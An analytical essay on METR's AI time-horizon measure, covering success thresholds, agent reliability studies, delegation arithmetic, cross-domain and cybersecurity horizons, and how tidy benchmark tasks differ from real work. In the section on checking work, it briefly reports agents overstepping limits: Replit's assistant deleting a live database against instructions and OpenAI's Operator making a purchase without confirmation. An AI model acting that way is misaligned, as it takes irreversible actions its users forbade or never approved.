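METR's headline figure is the task length at which an agent fails half the time. An agent's error rate can keep falling while it still fails half of its longer tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph, because METR had too few tasks hard enough to measure it. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at an "arbitrary 50% success level". Many of METR's tasks are still too hard for a model to complete 80% or 95% of the time. Marcus called reliability the key problem with generative AI and wrote that a graph based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance".

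Marcus did not deny that horizons were growing, and he granted that METR's graph for 80% success has the same general shape, with much shorter tasks. But he pointed out that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. His objection depends on how much shorter the tasks become as the required success rate rises, and on whether the tasks that agents complete dependably are getting longer as quickly as those they complete less dependably.

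### Horizons at an 80% success rate

In METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The table gives both for five 2025 models on the original suite, TH1. The 80% values for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that tracked METR's results as they appeared.

| Model | Release in 2025 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
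|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | April | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | August | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. At those rates, the 50% horizon would double roughly every 115 days and the 80% horizon about every 320. Someone who needed an agent to succeed four times in five therefore saw far less progress in 2025 than the growth in METR's headline measure, the 50% horizon.

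METR generally holds that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar. Witkin, who rejects the graph, agrees that the rate of improvement at 80% is similar, though the tasks are much shorter. This describes the years up to early 2025 fairly well, but not the rest of 2025, unless the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is misleading.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be partly a product of METR's method. METR reads both horizons off one curve with two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon and the slope β, so it does not measure the 80% horizon separately. If an agent improves only at day-long tasks, the fitted curve has to become flatter to match the new results, and a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter length. For example, if the 50% horizon rises from 60 minutes to 80 and β falls from 0.86 to 0.6, the 80% horizon drops from 12 minutes to 8, even though the agent has not become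 worse at any task. The METR note on the limits of the method warns of this effect and calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". The note favors a more flexible curve, but TH1 had too few tasks to fit one with many more adjustable numbers.

The fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026 also raised the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. Cutting Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by the full 20% would lower its ratio from 10.7 to about 8.6 if its 80% horizon stayed the same.

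Every 80% horizon in the table falls within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about two and 30 minutes, where a small change in an agent's success rate can move its 80% horizon by many minutes. The 80% horizons of 2025 are therefore poor evidence of either rapid growth or stagnation.

The best 80% horizon on METR's chart was about 1 hour 10 minutes early in 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, which is probably a rounded reading of the chart. Four hours would be a 16-fold increase on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in little more than a year. The 50% horizon also grew at least 16-fold over that period, from 59 minutes to 16 hours or more. The comparison is rough, since the early figures come from TH1 and the later ones from TH1.1, but it suggests that the 80% horizon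 fell behind the 50% horizon in 2025 and closed much of the gap in early 2026.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

Some work needs a success rate well above 80%. A 2025 essay published by the research institute Epoch AI argues that real tasks often require 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the standard example, but acknowledges that the right figure is unclear in general. The essay extends the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a 99% success rate and gets a horizon of less than a minute.

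With the figures in the table above, that calculation gives 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seven seconds for Claude Opus 4.5. The extrapolation is probably worthless, because at 99% the answer depends almost entirely on the slope, and METR has only a poor estimate of the slope. Taken literally, it would mean that the newer model was more than five times worse at dependable work, even though its 50% horizon was five times as long.

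The odds formula shows that a 99% horizon is much harder to measure than a 50% one. Suppose an agent has a β of 0.86, and METR's estimate of its success rate on tasks of some length is one percentage point too low. If the true rate is 50%, the estimated 50% horizon comes out about 5% too short. If the true rate is 99%, the measured 98% halves the odds of success, and the estimated 99% horizon comes out too short by a factor of 2.3.

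Measuring a 99% success rate directly would take a much larger suite. The METR note estimates that it needs about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks in a row, so it takes roughly 300 passes with no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is 1% or lower. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. On TH1's 14 tasks of one to four hours, an agent with a true success rate of 95% would get a perfect score about half the time, and one with a rate of 99% would do so 87% of the time, so a perfect score would be weak evidence of which rate an agent had.

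Running each of the 14 tasks many times would not help much. It would measure the agent's success on those tasks precisely, but the failures that matter at 99% success come from unusual tasks, and a small suite may not contain any. According to METR, the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on.

Measuring a 99% horizon also requires a suite with almost no faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks have broken scoring programs or impossible instructions, a perfect agent scores 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon comes out as zero. Existing benchmarks are far from that standard. METR removed or revised 68 of TH1's 170 tasks, mostly because of faults like these.

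METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. That is a reasonable guess over several years, but the 2025 figures show that those two trends can diverge for months, and 80% is far from 99%. Marcus is right that nobody has measured horizons at that level.

People do not reach 99% on METR's tasks either. Epoch AI notes that METR's human testers succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones. Epoch AI thinks this does little to excuse the agents' failures, because many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to a model.

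### What an average of 50% can hide

A success rate of 50% could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the other half. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

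"Every run" here means only about six to eight runs. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task would still pass six runs in a row 53% of the time, so GPT-5 may occasionally fail some of the tasks it solved in every run.

Even so, the pattern affects what a user can expect from repeating a task. Assuming GPT-5 has exactly a 50% chance on each task in the variable third, it would have an 83% chance of repeating a success on a randomly chosen task in this range, compared with 50% if every task were a coin toss. After a failure, a second attempt would have only a 17% chance of success. Three attempts would produce at least one success on 62.5% of tasks, compared with 87.5% if every task were a coin toss.

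An agent like this would be much more useful if someone could tell in advance which third a task belonged to. A company could then give the agent the tasks it completes dependably, without much supervision, and keep the tasks it would fail for its staff. METR's average does not help with this, because two tasks of equal length can be in different thirds.

### Reliability as more than a success rate

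Repeatability is only part of what engineers mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) took their definition from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, where regulators look at how a system fails as well as how often. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divides reliability into four parts.

| Part | What it means | How the study measured it |
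|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves in the same way each time it does the same task | Five runs of each task, compared by result, steps taken and cost |
| Robustness | Performance holds up when conditions change | Reworded instructions, tool failures, and changes to data formats and tool names |
| Predictability | Users can tell when the agent is likely to fail | The agent's stated confidence after a task, compared with the result |
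| Safety | Failures do limited harm | A language model reads each run, looks for broken rules and rates their severity |

The study scores the consistency of results on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Under the same assumption about GPT-5's variable third, it would score 0.67 on tasks near its horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same average success rate but a score of 0. An agent that failed every task would score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

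Predictability also has distinct components. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether it reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence after every task has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Its user knows that 30% of the results are wrong but can't use the reported confidence to tell which ones.

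Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service: the agent talks to a customer, looks things up in a database and makes changes such as refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

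Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The paper calls this an "industry-wide plateau" in a caption. These results are the most direct evidence for the sceptics' prediction that agents would stay unreliable.

The newer models were noticeably better calibrated and broke far fewer rules. But they were not much better at repeating a success, so agents still solved more tasks in at least one of five runs than in all five. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways and do not always choose the same one.

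Most models scored surprisingly close to their normal level when the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20% and renamed or reordered the data that the agents received. Rewording the request lowered scores more. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but mishandle "end my plan", although the newest models were modestly better at handling rewording too.

The overall score probably understates the progress a user would notice. It leaves out safety, where the newer models did much better, because Rabanser and colleagues did not want an average to hide rare disasters. It includes resistance to tool failures and format changes, where most models already scored near the maximum. It also counts changes in the order of the agent's steps as inconsistency, which matters to an auditor but not to someone who only needs the right answer. The study covers two benchmarks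 with one scaffold for each, and its safety scores depend on a language model's judgement.

None of these objections applies to the weak results on repeating a success. That measure uses only passes and failures, and even the latest models did not improve on it reliably across both benchmarks. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero for every model that allowed it. They think this may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

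### When delegating a task saves time

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends largely on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a person two hours and an agent completes such tasks half the time. If briefing the agent takes 10 minutes and checking its work takes 20, the person always spends those 30 minutes, and half the time must also do the task, which adds 60 minutes on average. Delegating then takes an average of 90 minutes instead of 120. If checking takes 60 minutes, the average is 130, which is 10 minutes longer than doing the task without the agent.

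In general, the average saving is

pT − b − c

where p is the agent's success rate, T is the time the person would need, b is the time spent on briefing and c is the time spent on checking. Delegation breaks even when p equals (b + c)/T. That is 25% with the 20-minute check and 58% with the 60-minute one.

The formula assumes that checking catches every failure and that a failed attempt contains nothing worth keeping. A user who skips the check saves the time it takes but will sometimes act on bad work. The next table adds that option, assuming that an unnoticed failure takes ten hours to fix, plus the time to redo the task. It shows the average minutes saved on the two-hour task, with negative numbers for losses.

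| Agent's success rate | 20-minute check | 60-minute check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | −10 | −250 |
| 80% | 66 | 26 | −34 |
| 95% | 84 | 44 | 74 |
| 99% | 89 | 49 | 103 |

With a 20-minute check, raising the success rate from 95% to 99% saves only five more minutes. The larger benefit comes when the agent is reliable enough that the user can stop checking, at about 97% in this example. If an unnoticed failure lost the user 100 hours, that threshold would be about 99.7%. In its note, METR similarly estimates that tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

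The same calculation also explains why people give agents tasks that the agents often fail. The agent in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of an hour, succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. That makes pT less than 10 minutes for the 12-minute task and 43 minutes for the two-hour task, and briefing and checking have to fit within that time. If checking is quick, the user gains more by handing over the longer task, even though the agent will probably fail at it. Marcus is right that a 50% horizon doesn't show what an agent can do dependably, but it is still relevant to whether the agent is useful.

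Trying again after a failure is less worthwhile. A second run needs no new briefing, but checking it takes another 20 minutes. With GPT-5's pattern of results, the second run succeeds 17% of the time and saves 20 minutes of work on average, which only offsets the check. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the second run would save a net 40 minutes.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By the same arithmetic, delegating a three-hour task saved time in March only if briefing and checking took less than 41 minutes. By October, the limit was 83 minutes. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that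 involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusted the success rates upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. From Google's data he gets about nine minutes. Handing over a 16-minute task at that success rate saves time only if briefing and checking take less than 13 minutes combined, so many of the tasks that agents do dependably are too short to be worth handing over one at a time.

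Doubling an agent's horizon also doesn't double the work it saves people. As the METR note points out, a better agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. In the formula, both p and c rise.

An agent's work is easy to check when it is a program with good tests, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that human review is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their imperfect reliability. Checking is much harder when the agent's action is the final result. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking the user to confirm. In the τ-bench runs, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time could be unacceptable for answering customers unsupervised but might be a good assistant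 to an employee who reads each reply before sending it.

Reliability requirements are highest in work where a single failure can kill people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, by the same rule that gives 300 tasks for a 99% success rate. The FAA instead requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. Language-model agents do not meet that condition, since their results can differ from run to run even at a temperature of zero.

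## Whether results on software tasks hold in other domains

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an agent with a five-hour time horizon on them could still be very bad at planning a conference. Epoch AI notes that, by some measures, people can do only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy remotely, and software work makes up an even smaller share.

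People who doubt that METR's results carry over to other work may mean that agents have much shorter horizons there, or that those horizons grow slowly or not at all. Suppose horizons in some field are 50 times shorter than in software. If they double every four months, they will reach today's software level in a little under two years. If they double every 20 months, that will take more than nine years.

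Soon after METR added o3 to its graph in April 2025, Marcus praised the care that had gone into the tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph*. But he rejected a forecast circulating on Twitter that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. That forecast extended both AI's level of performance on software tasks and its rate of improvement to all mental work.

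Progress in one domain can be a very poor guide to progress in others, as chess shows. Epoch AI cites the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who worked out that a similar graph based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. His conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative, but chess programs did become superhuman in 1997, and Go programs followed only in 2016. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes a similar point: speech recognition scores up to 2013 might have helped someone forecast the scores for 2015, but not the rapid improvement in reading comprehension after 2016. Chess engines and speech recognisers were specialised programs, though, whereas companies now sell one model for coding, mathematics and office work. That makes gains in one area more likely to appear in others, but the size of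 the effect has to be measured.

### METR's comparison of domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks and on driving data from Tesla cars. METR ran almost no new experiments for it, using published scores and taking human completion times from whatever source was available.

Published scores are often a single percentage for the whole benchmark. That is not enough to fit METR's curve, which has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope. For those benchmarks, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.87 in the form of the equation given earlier, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

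OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop jobs, shows roughly how the shortcut works. People took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 72% of the time. METR divides the time by the success rate to reflect the total time people would need per success, which gives 155 seconds. In spring 2025 the best system scored 42.5%, or odds of about 0.74. If every task were 155 seconds long, the horizon would be 155 × 0.74^(1/0.87), or just under two minutes. METR's own calculation uses the whole spread of task lengths. When METR tried the shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two.

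The table gives the results for the benchmarks where METR found a usable horizon and described it in figures.

| Test | Source of the human times | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite (software and research) | Mostly timed attempts | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | One researcher's rough times for similar problems: 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty | 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
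| MATH (contest problems) | The same researcher's attempts at 28 questions | 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Mock AIME (a US mathematics competition) | An assumed share of the 180-minute exam for each question | 50–200 minutes or more | About 3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | Estimates by two experts per question | 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| OSWorld and WebArena (using a computer or website) | Recordings of people doing the tasks | 40–100 times shorter than the software and reasoning tests | Similar |

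Models' time horizons were about as long on mathematics and science questions as on software tasks, but far shorter on computer use. The trend was similar in all of these domains, and METR found none in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The similarity between time horizons in software and mathematics is less impressive than it looks. The researcher, Thomas Kwa, assumed that the longest AIME question takes five times as long as the shortest. Since the exam has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes, the longest takes about 24 minutes. He also estimated that a strong student has a 10% chance of solving it, and dividing 24 minutes by that rate gives four hours. A horizon of an hour or more on this exam therefore depends heavily on the correction for failed attempts. METR did not apply that correction to its own suite, and it acknowledges that this may make software horizons look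 short by comparison.

Driving had by far the slowest growth. METR counted an hour of driving without the human taking over as success on an hour-long task, and found that the horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled about every 20 months. The data came from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may have switched the software on only where they expected it to work well. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla. Tesla's software is also not a language-model agent, so its slow progress is weak evidence about agents in offices. That progress does show that exponential growth can be too slow to matter much within a few years. Over five years, doubling every 20 months would turn a two-minute horizon into 16 minutes, while doubling every six months would turn it into about 34 hours.

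### Computer use after the study

Inaccurate mouse clicks explain part of the gap in computer use. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found such clicks in more than 75% of them, even though the agent had often planned the right steps. Clicking errors cannot explain the similarly poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure as text. METR put computer use about two years behind the software and reasoning tests. That is consistent with a gap of 40 to 100 times, which is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months each.

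Epoch AI expected OSWorld scores to exceed 85% by the end of 2025. Results from that autumn suggest this was too optimistic, since even a system allowed ten attempts at each task reached only 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of about 61% at the end of September was still a large gain. By the rough calculation above, it corresponds to a horizon of about four and a half minutes, almost two and a half times the spring figure. That is a doubling about every four months, almost the same rate as for software horizons that year.

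This estimate depends heavily on the assumed slope. METR found that its shortcut overstated growth on LiveCodeBench, where success falls more steeply with task length than the shortcut assumes. If the true slope on OSWorld were twice as steep, the same scores would imply a doubling every eight or nine months. Whatever the slope, if the odds of success kept rising at the 2025 rate, the score would be about 92% by November 2026, well above the 72% that people achieved. This projection suggests that OSWorld could not measure progress for much longer.

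AI agents are further behind on physical work. METR's note on the limits of the method put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR measured the same model's horizon on software tasks at about two hours.

### Short tasks that people still do

Epoch AI's essay starts with the question of why people still write their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour, if agents can do most hour-long tasks. One reason is that METR's figure is for software tasks at a 50% success rate. The other is that real tasks are tied to other work and depend on knowledge that the agent doesn't have.

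The essay uses emails its author had received to examine what would stop an AI from answering them. To reply to a message about a job, the AI would have to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would have to know what the two people had said in an earlier conversation. Giving an agent access to a calendar is easy, but giving it the conversations would mean recording much of people's working lives, which would create privacy and security problems.

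Cutting work into smaller pieces does not remove this difficulty. Epoch AI calls it absurd to conclude that an AI could do everything if it could do every one-second task, even though any job in principle consists of such tasks. Someone has to decide how to divide the job, carry the context from one piece to the next and work out which piece caused a failure.

Some office tasks depend on information that agents do not have, such as what was agreed in a meeting nobody recorded, and a better model would not fix that. This is a good argument against reading a one-hour horizon as the ability to do any hour of office work. It is a much weaker argument against the trend, and Epoch AI itself thinks the doubling time of METR's horizons deserves more attention than their current level. But some tasks could stay with people for years while measured horizons keep doubling, because companies have not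 reorganised their work to give agents the information.

### When length does not predict success

A time horizon is meaningful only if agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR treated this relationship as too weak to use if, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Time horizons were not meaningful for video questions, because accuracy fell only slowly as videos got longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that irrelevant footage was obscuring the effect of length, so it ran a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions annotated with how much of each video was relevant. The length of the relevant part also made almost no difference. A question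 about a long film may require no more steps than one about a short clip. Similarly, in its own suite, METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up.

The more surprising exception is a software benchmark, SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino and colleagues introduced in 2025. It consists of freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid. A job's price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with price. If an agent completes 30% of $200 jobs and 30% of $2,000 jobs, its success rate doesn't cross 50% at any price, so a "price horizon" would be meaningless. METR recommends reporting the share of the money an agent earns, or a plain average.

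METR found the result puzzling because the jobs resemble the work in its own task suite, and months later the note's author wrote that he still didn't know the reason. Price may be a poor guide to how long a job takes, since clients also pay for urgency or for work on an awkward old program. If so, measuring how long engineers take on the same jobs might restore the usual pattern. If it didn't, the problem would be in METR's measure and would affect software as much as any other field.

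### A second series from cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured time horizons on its own tasks, in which agents must find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. METR's 80% horizons for o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 20 to 27 minutes, so the two organisations also roughly agree on the length of the horizons.

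Estimates of the trend also eventually converged. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, or not quite threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months since late 2024, almost sixfold a year. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period. Leaving out any single model kept AISI's revised estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the revision shows how much a doubling time can depend on when it is calculated, and both of AISI's figures were based on few models.

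Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The size of the margin is hard to measure because AISI's suite, like METR's, had too few difficult tasks left. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. The limit keeps the horizons measurable and comparable, but results under it understate what the models can do.

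AISI also tested both models on simulated attacks on small company networks, which take much longer chains of actions. Mythos Preview completed one 32-step simulation, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts. It completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The networks had no active defences and the agents started with access to them, so an attack on a real company would be harder.

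AISI used its own tasks and experts, so this is a useful check on METR's numbers, but it is a weak test of whether the results hold outside software. METR's suite already includes cybersecurity, and AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader skill. Both kinds of work involve reading code and running commands, and in both the computer soon shows whether an attempt has worked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more areas and found rapid improvement in every area AISI had tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that AI systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of knowledge in biology and chemistry. Those tests have definite answers, so they are more like the GPQA questions than like running a laboratory.

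### Why checkable work may improve faster

AI models may have improved quickly at software, mathematics and science quizzes because a program can check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning depends on such checks because it rewards a model's successful attempts, and automatic scoring lets a company judge millions of attempts at little cost. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this training, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

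If this is right, benchmarks overrepresent the work AI agents do well. METR notes that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overstating ability at all, METR would need to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is difficult. The cross-domain study has the same weakness because, apart from the driving data, it uses only benchmarks, and METR says that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. Similar doubling times across these benchmarks therefore cannot show that AI is improving as quickly at work that a program cannot grade. METR says these tests mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

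The evidence for the explanation is mostly circumstantial. AISI dates its faster trend from late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which they train in this way. But spending on computing power also rose steeply in those years, and the two effects are hard to separate. Checkability also isn't enough by itself, because a program scores the computer-use test OSWorld too, and agents started far behind on it.

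More direct support comes from the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. In another task the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

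Those results fit the training explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that judgement is harder than coding and would lag however companies trained their models. They also show performance at only one date, so METR would have to repeat the two tasks on later models to find out whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or only started at a lower level.

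## Tidy test tasks and messy ones

Software is one of the fields in which agents did best, but METR's software tasks are tidier than most programmers' work. A real request may be vague, colleagues may disagree about what they want, and someone may change the code while the work is going on. METR calls such features messiness, and its test tasks mostly lack them. If agents improved steadily on tidy tasks but hardly at all on messy ones, METR's graph would keep rising while agents at work stayed as unreliable as the sceptics had forecast.

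### What the test tasks leave out

In an appendix to METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. The last column of the table adds an everyday example of each.

| Feature | METR's tasks | Real work, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A program scores every task, which limits open-ended goals and the need for sensible value judgements | A manager decides whether a report is good enough to send |
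| Other agents | None take part | Two teams have to agree on a design |
| Resources | Few tasks require careful use of anything scarce | The computing budget covers only three test runs |
| Mistakes | Very few tasks punish a single slip | One wrong command deletes a customer's records |
| Surroundings | Little changes unless the agent changes it | Colleagues edit the same files all day |

Kwa and colleagues also write that real work often demands high reliability. They kept the consequences of mistakes small in their test tasks partly to save money, because people fail more often when mistakes matter more, and METR then has to pay for more attempts.

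A long, hard task can still be tidy. Marcus, who admired METR's task collection, described one in which a programmer writes code to match payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The average time for an expert is 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to METR's data. The 3,000-word instructions spell out what the program must do, so the programmer never has to ask what counts as a duplicate. In a company, answering that question might take several meetings with people who disagree.

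Timothy B. Lee notes in his newsletter Understanding AI that METR's benchmark, like most AI benchmarks, consists of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. He considers this a deeper problem than the noise in METR's recent measurements.

The choice of tasks may also make progress look faster than it is. METR (2026) acknowledges in its note on the limits of time horizons that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. The suite is therefore less likely to include work that nobody expects models to manage soon, where progress would be slowest.

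### The messier half of METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues tested whether messiness affects models' performance by scoring their own tasks on 16 factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits the agent's resources or takes place in a changing environment. They scored every task that takes people at least a minute, which leaves out the very short SWAA questions, and then compared how models did on the messier and tidier halves.

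Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, even after adjusting for the tasks' length. But they also found that success rates rose at a similar pace in the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

Witkin reads METR's chart as showing that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argues that this chart should have been the headline result, since METR itself describes the messiness factors as capturing differences between its tasks and hard real-world ones. He adds that METR's work would have had far less impact if it had been. Kwa and colleagues instead emphasise that the trends in the two halves are similar, which they take as evidence that growth is not confined to artificial tasks.

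Witkin's 30% is a fair warning about how good agents were in early 2025, but it is not directly comparable with METR's better-known numbers. It is an average success rate over tasks from one minute to 30 hours long, and long tasks lower that average whether or not they are messy. With the slope used in the earlier examples, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on only 23% of ordinary four-hour tasks. The 30% also excludes the 66 SWAA tasks, the easiest part of the suite. An agent that completed all of those and 30% of the other 104 would score 57% overall. If METR had published a horizon for the messier half, its line would have been lower, but not much flatter if the trends really are similar.

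METR's evidence about the trend has a different weakness, because both halves of the comparison come from a tidy suite. A program scores even the messiest task, and no colleague ever interrupts. The comparison shows that slightly messier tasks follow the same trend as very tidy ones, but it provides little evidence about work that differs on all five counts in the table. Each half also contains only about 50 tasks, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference in growth.

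Kwa and colleagues concede much of this. They say their experiments do not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job, and that accurate forecasts may require more realistic benchmarks. One reader of Witkin's essay replied that both sides should be more specific. He said the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics would help most by stating exactly how far they expect the trend to carry over.

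### Work that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR examined the first difference in the table, automatic scoring. Automatic (or algorithmic) scoring runs a program on the finished work. Holistic scoring is based on whether a person could use the work as delivered. For software, a natural holistic test is whether a project's maintainers would merge a pull request, which means accepting a proposed change into the project's code.

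METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The tasks had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. They came from a trial in which METR had found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The agent ran in a basic scaffold with the project's software already installed. It could not see the tests that the human author had written, so it could not tailor its code to them. METR excluded the several runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub.

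The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way. The agent's measured horizon of about an hour implies a success rate of about 43% on a task of 1.3 hours, so on this measure the real tasks were about as hard as METR's artificial ones. METR's staff then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks and found none fit to merge as it stood, including the four that had passed every test.

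| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The 25% in the first row represents one run, whose code had a fault that the human author's tests did not catch. Most of the other problems are the kind that one more instruction might fix, such as a reminder to write the documentation. But every run had at least three of the five problems, and nine of the 15 runs had four or more.

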